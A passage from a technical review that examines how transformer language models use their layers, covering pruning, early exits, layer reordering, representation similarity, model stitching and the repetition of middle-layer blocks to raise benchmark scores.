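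They also measured how unmodified models score when stopped halfway through their layers. MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, are multiple-choice tests. Natural Questions and TriviaQA require the model to write out answers to factual questions.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | Llama 2 7B, first 16 | Llama 3 8B, 32 layers | Llama 3 8B, first 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
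| MMLU | 46.0 | 38.9 | 66.5 | 27.6 |
| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 31.5 | 60.0 | 28.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.5 | 38.6 | 78.7 | 33.9 |
| Natural Questions | 25.1 | 0.06 | 30.3 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 | 0.6 | 65.5 | 0.0 |

Stopping Llama 2 7B halfway through its layers reduced its score on Natural Questions from 25.1% to practically zero, but its MMLU score by only seven points. The other multiple-choice scores are worse than they look, because guessing gets about 25%. On HellaSwag, the model kept only about a fifth of its lead over guessing. In Llama 3 8B, even the MMLU score fell almost to chance. Meta trained Llama 3 on far more text than Llama 2, and Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that longer training makes a model's intermediate layers less usable as exits.

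They offer two reasons why written answers suffer most. In a multiple-choice test, the right option only has to score higher than a few others, while in a written answer, each right token has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Errors also accumulate, so a model that gets each token right 90% of the time completes a five-token answer correctly only 59% of the time.

Another likely cause is that the unembedding has difficulty reading an unfinished stream, and one of their experiments helps separate this from the loss of computation. They trained Llama 2 7B further, skipping layers at random and applying the unembedding at every depth. This reduced the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text at layer 16 from 1,900 to 8.1, compared with 4.3 at full depth. Its score on Natural Questions at layer 16 rose only to 4%. The model could now predict ordinary text fairly well from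 halfway, but it still needed the second half of its layers to produce most of the facts it could produce at full depth.

This weakens Gromov and colleagues' conclusion from MMLU that the shallower layers probably hold most of a model's knowledge. MMLU questions are multiple-choice, and recognising the correct answer among four may take much less processing than producing it.

### Reasoning and long answers

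Removing layers can harm a model's ability to write solutions much more than its ability to answer multiple-choice questions. By 2025, removing 20–30% of a model's layers had a reputation for barely reducing performance, largely because of multiple-choice results. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from models in four families, then retrained each model on answers that its intact version had written. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required a written solution.

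The retraining data might have been too general, so the researchers retrained all the weights of three models on GSM8K's own training problems. Llama 3.1 8B, which had fallen from 79.3% to 0.9% after the removal, recovered only to 51.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B had fallen from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral 7B, which scored 46.1% when intact, reached only 11.3%.

Shrestha and colleagues then removed single layers to see which abilities failed. Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance in maths and programming but left summaries of news articles largely intact. The depth of these layers differed between models. Repetition, which is common in shortened models, did not explain the drops, because Qwen and Llama still wrote fluent text when their maths scores collapsed. With layer 24 removed, Mistral rambled on after giving a valid answer but lost no accuracy.

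To test arithmetic separately from long writing, the researchers asked for the answers to 200 small sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused substantial losses. With a quarter of the layers gone, average accuracy across three model families fell to 29%, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. Programs also contained more errors, such as a square bracket closed with a round one. Length alone cannot explain the damage, since the models could still write long summaries but got worse at sums that needed only one token. This is better evidence for the reasoning explanation than Gromov and colleagues had.

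Even much heavier retraining may not repair these abilities. Shrestha and colleagues found that Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed, solved 13% of the small sums after further training on about 94 billion tokens, while the original model solved 58%. They treat this only as suggestive, because Minitron lost more layers than their own models and its makers chose those layers and the training data differently.

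Removing layers does more damage on tasks that need long reasoning. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that write out long reasoning before they answer, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. The researchers removed up to three layers and allowed between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The intact models solved more problems when they could reason for longer. With two or three layers removed, Qwen3-8B was much less accurate, and extra reasoning hardly helped. Its MMLU score fell only gradually as the researchers removed more layers, but its score on AIME 2024, thirty problems from an American mathematics competition, was near zero once a tenth of the layers were removed.

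The paper is inconsistent about the effect of removing a single layer. Its introduction describes a collapse on AIME, but its main results show that Qwen3-8B still benefited from longer reasoning without one layer. In further tests with the full 8,192 tokens, versions missing one layer solved 43–48% of the AIME problems on average, which supports the main results. Removing one layer did substantially harm the other model, s1.1-7B.

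Wang and colleagues also counted answers that got stuck in a loop, repeating the same long string at least ten times. When they removed the layers whose output most resembled their input, the share of looping answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 10% to 40% with one layer missing and to 100% with two. When they instead merged neighbouring layers by combining their weights, the shares were 3% and 10%. Retraining on up to 10,000 worked solutions almost eliminated the loops, but it did not restore the lost accuracy, and the gap to the intact model still widened as the reasoning grew longer, so the loops were more a symptom of the failure than its cause.

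A small loss in performance that rarely affects short answers can ruin long ones. Suppose a missing layer causes one fatal error per thousand tokens on average. A 100-token answer would avoid one 90% of the time, but a 5,000-token answer would do so less than 1% of the time. This overstates the problem, because real models can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. But after losing a layer, s1.1-7B checked its work at most 0.9 times per AIME answer, down from about 2.2.

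A layer can thus be redundant for MMLU but necessary for a competition problem, and averaging over ordinary text can also hide the harm from skipping it.

### Why deeper layers may count for little

The design of the residual stream may be one reason MMLU scores are so insensitive to the loss of deep layers. Layers in a pre-norm model read a normalised copy of the stream, so their updates tend to have a similar size at any depth, while the stream itself grows as updates accumulate. Suppose the stream starts with a variance of 1 and every layer adds an independent update with a variance of 1. After 15 layers the stream's variance is 16, and the next update is a quarter as long as the stream. After 63 layers, the next update is only an eighth as long and barely changes the stream's direction.

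Rescaling also makes deep layers less sensitive to one another. Each layer divides its input by the stream's size, so as that size grows, the layer responds less to any small change in the stream. The Jacobian of the whole layer therefore approaches the identity matrix, which is the Jacobian of a skipped layer.

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why nearly half the layers in many current models contribute less than expected. Their best-controlled evidence comes from two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in the position of normalisation. In the pre-norm model, they could remove most layers after the first with little loss of performance. In the post-norm model, the early layers were dispensable and the deep ones mattered. Their evidence from large pre-norm models is weaker because they measured the effect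 of removing layers on MMLU, the test where damage is least likely to show.

Papers also disagree about how fast the stream grows. The abstract of *The Curse of Depth* says that the variance grows exponentially with depth, but the paper's proof shows only that growth is between linear and exponential. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth. If the variance grows linearly, as in the example above, the 80th layer's update would still be about a ninth as long as the stream, which is small but not negligible.

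Sun and colleagues propose dividing each layer's normalised input by the square root of the layer's depth. This slows the growth in variance, and it lowered prediction error in models with up to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that models trained this way made no more use of their later layers than ordinary models did. If so, growing variance is unlikely to be the whole cause. Extra layers also keep helping well beyond the usual depth. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512.

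*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined what deeper layers do, mainly using the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and ten GSM8K problems. The layers' updates stayed about the same size relative to the residual stream through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and grew again in the last few layers. If only accumulating variance were responsible, the decline would be gradual, so training must have given the two halves different roles.

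To find those roles, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much every later layer's update changed. Later updates changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half but little when it was in the second, although the current prediction changed about as much in both cases. They then skipped layers only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. They conclude that the first half gathers information that later layers and later tokens use, while the second half mostly adjusts the prediction of the next token.

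They also found no sign that models use more of their depth on harder problems. The influence of the later layers did not grow with the difficulty of competition problems or with the number of factual reasoning steps a question required. When they predicted the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread a similar computation over more, smaller steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found that the share of layers doing substantial work stayed about the same in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained for long reasoning did not use a larger share, which suggests that they reason better by writing more rather than by processing each token more deeply.

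Removing layers damages mathematics, even though Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of the model has almost no effect on later tokens. They kept the text fixed, so skipping a layer could not change which tokens came next. Long reasoning can still depend on the second half when a model generates its own text, because those layers help choose each token, which then goes back in at the first layer and can affect everything written afterwards. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' examples, a shortened model calculated that 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day produce 364 eggs instead of 192, and then multiplied the wrong number by seven to get the weekly total.

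## Running the middle layers out of order, and whether they share a representation

Reordering layers, unlike skipping them, keeps every layer's computation and changes only the input each layer receives. If the middle layers read and write information in the same format, reordering them should do less harm than removing them. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett et al., 2024) found that it did less harm in frozen models and concluded that the middle layers share a representation. However, "sharing a representation" can mean several things, and only some of them have good evidence.

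### Six ways to run the middle layers

Most experiments used the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. The researchers kept the first and last few layers unchanged and altered progressively longer stretches of the middle. They tested Llama on the ARC science questions, HellaSwag, GSM8K, WinoGrande (identifying what a pronoun refers to) and LAMBADA (predicting a word from a long passage). They rescaled each score so that guessing counted as 0 and the intact model as 1, then took the median.

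The table shows each change in a seven-layer model whose middle is layers 3 to 5, with the least harmful change first.

| Change to the middle | Order of layers |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | 1-2-(3, 4 and 5 side by side, three times)-6-7 |
| Random order | for example, 1-2-4-5-3-6-7 |
| Reversed order | 1-2-5-4-3-6-7 |
| Parallel | 1-2-(3, 4 and 5 side by side)-6-7 |
| Skipped | 1-2-6-7 |
| Middle repeat | 1-2-4-4-4-6-7 |

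All the changes except the last made scores fall gradually as the altered stretch of layers grew. Running layers in the wrong order gave better scores than skipping them, so the layers must have produced something useful even from unfamiliar input. Sun and colleagues compare the layers to painters on an assembly line, who each add a few strokes to a canvas and can still work if their order changes.

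The ranking of random and reversed order fits the first-order argument for two layers. For a stretch of $M$ layers, with every update $F_i$ and Jacobian $J_i$ taken at the input $x$, the normal output is roughly

$$x + \sum_i F_i + \sum_{i<j} J_jF_i$$

The last sum contains each later layer's response to each earlier one, which gives 45 pairs for ten layers. Reversing the layers replaces every $J_jF_i$ with $J_iF_j$, while a random order keeps half of the pairs in their trained order on average. Sun and colleagues suggest the same explanation in words. They averaged their random-order results over ten orders.

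In the parallel version, all the middle layers receive the same input, and the next layer receives the average of their outputs. Since each output includes the input, the average is

$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i F_i(x)$$

This removes the interactions between layers, but it also divides their total update by $M$. The smaller update may be why running layers in parallel did worse than reversing them, and why looping helped. Each loop adds another $1/M$ of the combined update, so about $M$ loops would restore its usual size. In Llama 2 7B, the best number of loops did grow roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, except when nearly all the layers ran in parallel. Sun and colleagues offer a different explanation, that some layers contribute only after the layers they depend on have added their output to the stream. Looping both increases the update and lets layers use each other's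 output, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

In middle repeat, Sun and colleagues replaced the whole middle stretch with copies of its central layer, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing. Most of the extra harm compared with skipping the middle must come from running one layer over and over, because skipping also loses any different jobs the middle layers do, yet does far less damage. Sun and colleagues instead took the fall in performance as a sign that the middle layers do different jobs. Their appendix supports the explanation based on repetition, because with copies of the central layer, the hidden states drifted away from one another and their variance shot up in the last two layers. Replacing a single layer can be almost harmless. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found a mean KL divergence below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers.

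Skipping equal percentages of layers had much the same effect in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in order. The BERT results are harder to interpret because the standard evaluation retrains the model for each task, which lets it adapt to the new order. In separate tests that froze BERT's own weights and trained only an added output layer, the looped parallel version sometimes beat the intact model.

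### The cost in perplexity, and the tasks that suffer

Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, ran similar tests on Llama 2 7B and report perplexities, which show the size of the damage more clearly. The intact model scored 6.2 on a sample of web and other text. Shuffling ten layers, from 15 to 25, raised this to 9.1. The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) therefore fell from 16% to 11%, though the researchers describe the effect as surprisingly low. Running layers 17 to 27 in parallel gave 9.3. In that test they added the layers' updates together instead of averaging them, so the total kept roughly its normal size after a single pass.

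Running neighbouring layers in pairs did much less damage per layer. Layers 15 and 16, for example, receive the same input, and their combined output goes to layers 17 and 18. Calvo González and colleagues paired layers 4 to 29 at the same perplexity of 9.1, which reduced the sequential steps from 32 to 19. Groups of three worked less well. To first order, a pair loses only one interaction, $J_2F_1$, and each pair still receives the output of the pairs before it. Small local changes in the order of the middle layers are therefore much less harmful than a complete loss of order.

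Running layers 14 to 28 in parallel pairs left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, at 45.3% compared with 45.8%. Starting the pairs at layer 10 reduced it to 35.2%, leaving about half of the model's original lead over guessing. HellaSwag accuracy fell much less, from 78.2% to 73.7%. Gromov and colleagues saw the opposite pattern when they removed layers from the larger Llama 2 70B, where HellaSwag accuracy fell immediately and MMLU accuracy held up. Running layers in parallel and removing them evidently disrupt different things, so neither test shows in general which tasks depend most on depth.

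Sun and colleagues found that scores on GSM8K and ARC fell fastest under most changes, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande held up better. They conclude that mathematics and reasoning depend more on layer order than tasks where general meaning is enough do. In one of their examples, a problem asks for the cost of three sets of clothes. Llama with a few layers run in parallel sets up the right multiplications but calculates 3 × $16.50 as $50.50 and 3 × $42 as $142. Shrestha and colleagues found similar failures in small sums after removing layers.

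Their conclusion about order goes a little further than the evidence, because GSM8K and ARC scores also fell fastest when layers were skipped and the rest ran in order. These tasks may simply be sensitive to any disturbance. Long answers cannot be the only cause of that sensitivity, since ARC is multiple-choice. A cleaner test would check whether reversal loses more of its advantage over skipping on GSM8K than on HellaSwag.

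Reordering layers may do more harm in other kinds of transformer. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studies tabular foundation models, which predict missing entries in tables of data. Across 60 datasets, shuffling the layers reduced average accuracy from 80.6% to 65.0%, and reversing them reduced it to 68.2%. Unlike in Llama, reversing did less harm than shuffling. The comparison with language models is rough, because reversing all the layers also moves the first and last ones, which harms language models too.

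### Similarity between layers

To support the idea of a shared representation, Sun and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between hidden states at different depths. In Llama 2 13B, the states fell into clear groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the large middle group, and the last one or two layers. Within the middle group, even distant layers had similar states. The groups in Llama 2 7B also matched the layers that could be skipped or swapped, which the researchers consider stronger evidence than the similarity itself.

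Some of this similarity would appear whatever the layers compute, because each state in the residual stream still contains the earlier ones. Similarity also doesn't predict which models tolerate reordering better. Sun and colleagues found the same division into early, middle and final layers in Pythia models, but reordering hurt Pythia 6.9B more than Llama 2 7B.

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) compared similarity with tolerance in more detail in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They tested the 36-layer Qwen3-8B on questions from six subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They made one map of how similar the layers' next-token probabilities were, using a symmetric form of KL divergence instead of the cosine between hidden states. They made a second map of how accuracy changed when they skipped or repeated each possible block.

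Both maps had boundaries at layers 6 and 25. Skipping or repeating a block that spanned layer 6 ruined accuracy. Beyond layer 25, the layers produced similar token probabilities, and skipping them did little harm. Between layers 6 and 25, repeating some blocks raised accuracy slightly.

The agreement at layer 25 is weaker evidence of a change in format than the boundary at layer 6. If the model predicts nearly the same tokens after layer 28 as after layer 32, skipping the layers in between should hardly change the answer, even if the hidden states have little else in common. The boundary at layer 6 is far from the output and affects repetition as well as skipping. Westerhoff and colleagues call the result correlational and note that it comes from one model and one benchmark.

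Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, compares how two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Its result does not change if one layer's whole space rotates, so two layers can score a perfect 1 while storing the same information along completely different directions, which a later layer with fixed weights could not read. CKA was also a poor guide to which layer to remove. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia used it to choose layer 7, and removing that layer raised perplexity by 9.6%. Testing which layers could be swapped led to layer 17 instead, whose removal raised perplexity by only 2.5%.

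### What a shared mean vector does to cosine similarity

Hidden states at a given depth often have a large component in common, whatever the text. Write two states as $h_1 = m + d_1$ and $h_2 = m + d_2$, where $m$ is the common part and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are specific to each text. If all three vectors are perpendicular and $d_1$ and $d_2$ have the same length,

$$\cos(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \|d\|^2}$$

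When $m$ is three times as long as $d_1$ and $d_2$, the similarity is 0.9, even though the text-specific parts are orthogonal. Centring, which subtracts the mean vector from the states before comparing them, removes this effect and would give 0 here. A few very large coordinates can also inflate the similarity. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that in Pythia 12B, two coordinates that first become large at layer 4 dominate the variation in the hidden states of later layers.

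In the blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng (2026) compared raw and centred similarities in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. He used four sentences: a fact about photosynthesis, a line of verse about the moon and the tide, and a Chinese translation of each. At every layer, he averaged each sentence's hidden states into one vector and compared the vectors in pairs. The raw similarities rose from 0.4–0.6 at the embedding to nearly 1 by about layer 5. Averaged over all layers, they were 0.920 for a sentence and its translation, 0.882 for different sentences in the same language, and 0.835 for pairs that differed in both content and language.

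Centring made the differences much clearer. In the first few layers, sentences in the same language were most alike. From about layer 10 to layer 50, each sentence was most like its translation, and the representations of sentences with different content pointed in opposing directions. Near the end, the similarity between translations dropped sharply again. Ng interprets this as encoding, then reasoning in a language-independent format, then decoding. He notes that the middle region closely matches the layers that are useful to repeat in his model.

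With only four sentences, however, much of the opposition comes from the arithmetic of centring. Subtracting the mean forces the four vectors to add up to zero. If they have equal lengths, their six pairwise cosine similarities must add up to −2, an average of −1/3, even if the sentences are unrelated. If the two translation pairs each have a similarity of 0.8, the other four pairs must average −0.9. The opposition is therefore poor evidence for Ng's view that the model actively separates content from language. Centring does not determine which pairs are positive, so the shift from grouping by language to grouping by content is a real observation about these sentences. It could still reflect genre as much as meaning, since one text is a plain fact and the other a line of verse.

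Even with thousands of sentences, this experiment could not show that the middle layers share a format, because it compares different texts at the same layer. Repeating or reordering layers depends on whether one layer can use another's output. If layer 40 stored everything in a rotated version of layer 20's coordinates, the rotation would not change any of the measured similarities, but layer 20 could no longer use layer 40's output.

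### Reading one layer with a tool made for another

A more direct test trains a simple tool to read hidden states at one depth, then applies it unchanged at another. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* does this for predictions of the next token. The logit lens, which uses the final unembedding unchanged, fails badly in some models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction is often just the input token in more than half the layers. The tuned lens first translates the state at layer $l$ with a learned matrix and a learned vector:

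$$h \mapsto A_l h + b_l$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$, with the model frozen, to make the resulting token probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This substantially reduced perplexity in every model family tested.

These translations would be unnecessary if every layer used exactly the final layer's format, but the middle layers' formats can still be related. Some of the improvement may come from the vector $b_l$, which can supply whatever later layers add to every text without changing the format. In Pythia 12B, a translation trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest increase in prediction error, and the increase was larger when the hidden states' patterns of variation were less alike. The evidence suggests that the format changes slowly with depth, except for sharper changes where the large coordinates appear and at the final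 layer.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) finds a sharper boundary in a model that solves digit puzzles from clues. The researchers trained 243 probes, simple classifiers that detect facts about the puzzle in a layer's hidden state. Probes trained on any of layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on all four of those layers, while probes from layers 1 to 3 failed on all later layers. Layers 4 to 7 apparently represent the same facts in the same directions.

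*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for grammar in a Greek version of Llama 3.1 8B. Classifiers trained to detect word order at one layer between about 5 and 19 worked across much of that range. A classifier trained on layers 20 to 31 did worse than chance on earlier layers. However, the classifiers received only four summary statistics per sentence (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis). These would stay the same if a layer shuffled all its coordinates, so the result gives little evidence about whether the layers share directions.

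### Splicing layers from different models

Combining layers from two models tests whether compatibility comes from the architecture or from a shared training history. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English maths problems and another on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They then replaced the first few and last few layers of the maths model with the layers at the same depths in the other model, so the order of the layers never changed.

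They chose these positions after comparing the weights before and after training. Language training mainly changed attention near the two ends of the model, while maths training mainly changed the second half. Undoing the changes to the maths model's first five and last two layers did not reduce its gains in maths. The table gives average accuracy on school maths problems in each language, with no further training after the splice.

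| Accuracy (%) | Original model | Language version | Maths version | Spliced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 |

The spliced model beat both of its sources in Swahili and Telugu, but did worse than the maths version in Bengali and Japanese, at least with the default choice of layers. A single model trained on both the Swahili and maths data averaged 32.1%, almost the same as the splice. All four results still bear on whether the layers share a format, because every spliced model worked without an adapter between the two sets of layers.

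Bandarkar and colleagues expected to need a transition zone, where they averaged the weights of the two models, but it brought no significant benefit. They suggest that 30,000 to 40,000 training examples were too few to make the models' internal formats diverge much, and that longer training would make a transition zone necessary. Tuned lens results independently support the suggestion that the formats stayed similar. Translations trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by further training LLaMA, and on a set of chat conversations they did as well as translations trained on Vicuna itself.

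Models trained separately from different random starting weights need an adapter. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, connected the lower layers of one frozen image network to the upper layers of another:

$$\text{stitched model} = A_{>l} \circ s \circ B_{\le l}$$

Here $B_{\le l}$ is the first $l$ layers of network $B$, $A_{>l}$ is the rest of network $A$, and $s$ is a simple linear map, the only part trained during stitching. Networks with the same architecture and training data could be stitched together after any layer with almost no loss of accuracy. When the lower half came from an untrained network, the stitched model performed badly, especially at later layers, so the map was not learning the whole task by itself.

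Joining the same networks without a map would fail even if they computed the same thing. Suppose one network is a copy of the other with its neurons in a different order. The copy's weights match its new numbering, so it gives identical answers. But if its neuron 5 holds the value that the original has in neuron 80, the original's upper layers will apply the wrong weights to it. Nothing makes two separate training runs settle on the same numbering.

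The layers of one transformer do not have this problem, because they all add to the same stream during training. Layer 30 can therefore learn to read a feature from the direction layer 10 wrote it in. Two fine-tuned copies of a model also inherit the same directions. Shared directions are the best-supported meaning of a shared representation, and they would explain why reordered layers can still read much of what they receive. The order of the layers can still matter, since the writer and reader in the three-coordinate example share every coordinate, yet swapping them changes the result.

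A trained map can also hide differences in format. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small image networks, a trained map could connect a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suspect that the map finds some other input that happens to produce the right answer, rather than recreating what the earlier layer normally receives. When a frozen language model runs a block twice, the late output also goes into an earlier layer, but no trained map adjusts it.

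## Repeating a block of middle layers

Hobbyists produced the best-known evidence that running a block of layers twice can raise a frozen model's benchmark scores, and much of that evidence is based on a few dozen questions.

### A model stitched from overlapping layers

In November 2023, Alpindale, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, released Goliath-120b, a model made by combining layers from two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B, Xwin and Euryale. Ng (2026) lists the layers in *LLM Neuroanatomy*. Layers 0 to 15 of Xwin come first, followed by layers 8 to 23 of Euryale, 17 to 31 of Xwin and 25 to 39 of Euryale. The pattern continues up to layers 65 to 79 of Xwin, for a total of 137 layers. Each switch between models returns the residual stream to a point seven or eight layers earlier.

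Goliath still wrote coherent text. Ng tried it informally and thought it was decent but not a breakthrough. He was impressed that it worked at all.

Goliath repeats layers only approximately, because the second pass through each depth uses the other model's weights. Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly keep the same internal directions, which would help explain why the joined layers still worked together. We can't tell from Goliath whether extra depth is useful, because it changes the depth and mixes two models at the same time.

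### Searching every possible block

In 2023, Ng had also noticed that chat models could read a question written in Base64, which encodes text as an unreadable string of characters, and answer it in Base64. This gave him the idea that early layers encode the input, middle layers reason and late layers decode the result, which he later tested with the English and Chinese sentences. If he was right, running the middle layers twice might let a model do more reasoning without any extra training.

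To test this, he defined a setting by two numbers, $i$ and $j$. A model with $N$ layers runs them in the order

$$0, 1, \dots, j-1,\; i, i+1, \dots, N-1$$

so layers $i$ to $j-1$ run twice. With nine layers, the setting (2, 7) gives 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-2-3-4-5-6-7-8. There are $N(N+1)/2$ possible blocks, which makes 3,240 for the 80 layers of Qwen2-72B, or 3,241 settings with the unaltered model included.

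Ng ran the search on two gaming graphics cards and spent a few minutes on each setting, so he needed very short tests. One test had 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of 74,088,893,247, and the model had to answer them without writing out intermediate steps. The other used scenarios from EQ-Bench, in which the model reads about a social situation and rates how strongly a character feels certain emotions. He chose two very different tasks because he hoped that a setting that improved both would improve the model in general.

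The arithmetic probe gives partial credit. The scoring program pads the shorter number with zeros, measures the relative error, and reduces the score in proportion to the missing digits. If the right answer is 4,302,459 and the model writes 430,245, leaving off only the last digit, it scores about 0.86. A rough guess of 4,000,000 scores 0.93. A setting can therefore raise the score by making the model write numbers of the right length, without making it calculate any better.

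The best setting for Qwen2-72B was (45, 52), which runs layers 45 to 51 twice. Ng applied it to a fine-tuned version of the model and submitted the result, RYS-XLarge, to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where it took first place. The leaderboard averaged scores on six benchmarks: IFEval (following explicit instructions), BBH (varied reasoning puzzles), the hardest level of MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-PRO.

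The page for the unrepeated model, *calme 2.1 qwen2 72b*, makes it possible to check what Ng's percentages mean.

| Benchmark | Original | Layers 45–51 run twice | Change in points | Ng's published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.05% |
| BBH | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.51% |
| MATH, level 5 | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.16% |
| GPQA | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.58% |
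| MuSR | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.72% |
| MMLU-PRO | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.31% |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 | +2.61% |

The published gains are relative percentages. The 17.72% gain on MuSR is a rise of 3.57 points from a low starting score, and the average score rose by 1.14 points. Nearly all of the average gain came from MuSR and MATH, since the changes on the other four benchmarks almost cancel out. Writing as dnhkng in the forum post *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, Ng claimed better performance on all the leaderboard's benchmarks, but his table shows that the IFEval score fell.

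Other people then fine-tuned the model with repeated layers. dfurman trained one descendant on 1,500 rows of data and reports in *CalmeRys 78B Orpo v0.1* that it led the leaderboard in October 2024. Ng reports that descendants of RYS-XLarge still held the top four places in early 2026. These rankings are poor evidence that repetition helps, because they combine the effects of the extra layers and further training. Ng also came to believe that some of the leaderboard's entrants were training on the test questions.

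### Is the block a single circuit?

Before trying blocks, Ng repeated single middle layers of Qwen2-72B several times. Scores almost always fell, and the few gains were small enough to be noise. He concluded that the layers of a successful block work together like the steps of a recipe, so repeating one layer achieves nothing, but repeating the whole block lets the model refine its first result. In his view, training forms such blocks as indivisible circuits, and a sweep over all settings finds their boundaries.

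Ng found what looked like clear boundaries in GLM-4.7, a newer model. When the repeated block started at layer 35, maths scores did not improve until the block reached about layer 43, and they fell back once it extended past about layer 46. Ng took this to mean that a shorter block leaves out part of the circuit and a longer one includes part of the next one. Scores on the emotion probe showed no matching region of improvement.

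Boundaries like these could arise even if no single unit fits exactly between them. Several computations might overlap in the same layers, so that repeating a layer helps some and harms others. The best block to repeat would then be the one whose gains most outweigh its losses, and moving either end could turn the net gain into a loss. A forum commenter, taliesinb, proposed this explanation and called a helpful block a happy accident.

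If a block is indivisible, repeating only part of it should achieve little. Ng's follow-up post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, contains evidence on this from Qwen3.5-27B. He measured 397 promising settings on larger tests of 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotion scenarios. Only four of them were not beaten by another setting that used the same or less compute.

| Layers run twice | Extra layers | Maths gain | Emotion gain |
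|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | +0.0179 | +0.0945 |
| 31–33 | 3 | +0.0207 | +0.0972 |
| 30–34 | 5 | +0.0279 | +0.0979 |
| 26–33 | 8 | +0.0279 | +0.1009 |

Repeating layer 33 alone produced 94% of the emotion gain from the eight-layer block, and 64% of its much smaller maths gain. Ng still sees a circuit, with an essential core around layers 30 to 34 and neighbours that add a little. But the core is not indivisible, because repeating just one of its layers gives most of the benefit. Ng partly concedes this, joking that calling layer 33 a block makes the story nicer.

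This result also casts doubt on the earlier evidence against single layers. In the same post, Ng reports running each of the 64 layers two to eight times in a row and scoring all 448 settings on the small probes. The best gain on the 16 emotion scenarios was +0.0131, from running layer 27 twice. Since these settings included repeats of layer 33, the same change must have gained at most 0.0131 on 16 scenarios, compared with 0.0945 on 139. A probe that can miss most of an effect this large could also have missed useful single layers in Qwen2-72B.

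Ng also tried repeating layers that were not next to each other. He trained a statistical model on his measurements and used it to rank two million candidates. Of the candidates he then tested, the one the model ranked highest repeated three layers around positions 19, 43 and 51, and gained 0.08 on emotion and 0.03 on maths. These scores are uncertain because they come from the small probes, but they don't suggest that the repeated layers must form a continuous block.

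In dnhkng's thread, a reader called hashmap reported that in an 80-layer model, running layers 48 to 53 backwards on the repeat made little difference. Their order should have mattered more if the layers were like steps in a recipe. Two extra passes through those layers raised the overall score from 0.54 to 0.77, while Ng's own setting raised it by less than 0.01. These figures are weak evidence, because hashmap picked the questions informally and let an AI model write some of them. The small effect of reversing the layers does fit what Sun and colleagues found in the middle layers of Llama 2.

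A more direct test would omit one layer at a time from the second pass. If layers 45 to 51 form a seven-step recipe, each omission should remove most of the gain. Ng's sweeps could not show this because they varied only where the block started and ended.

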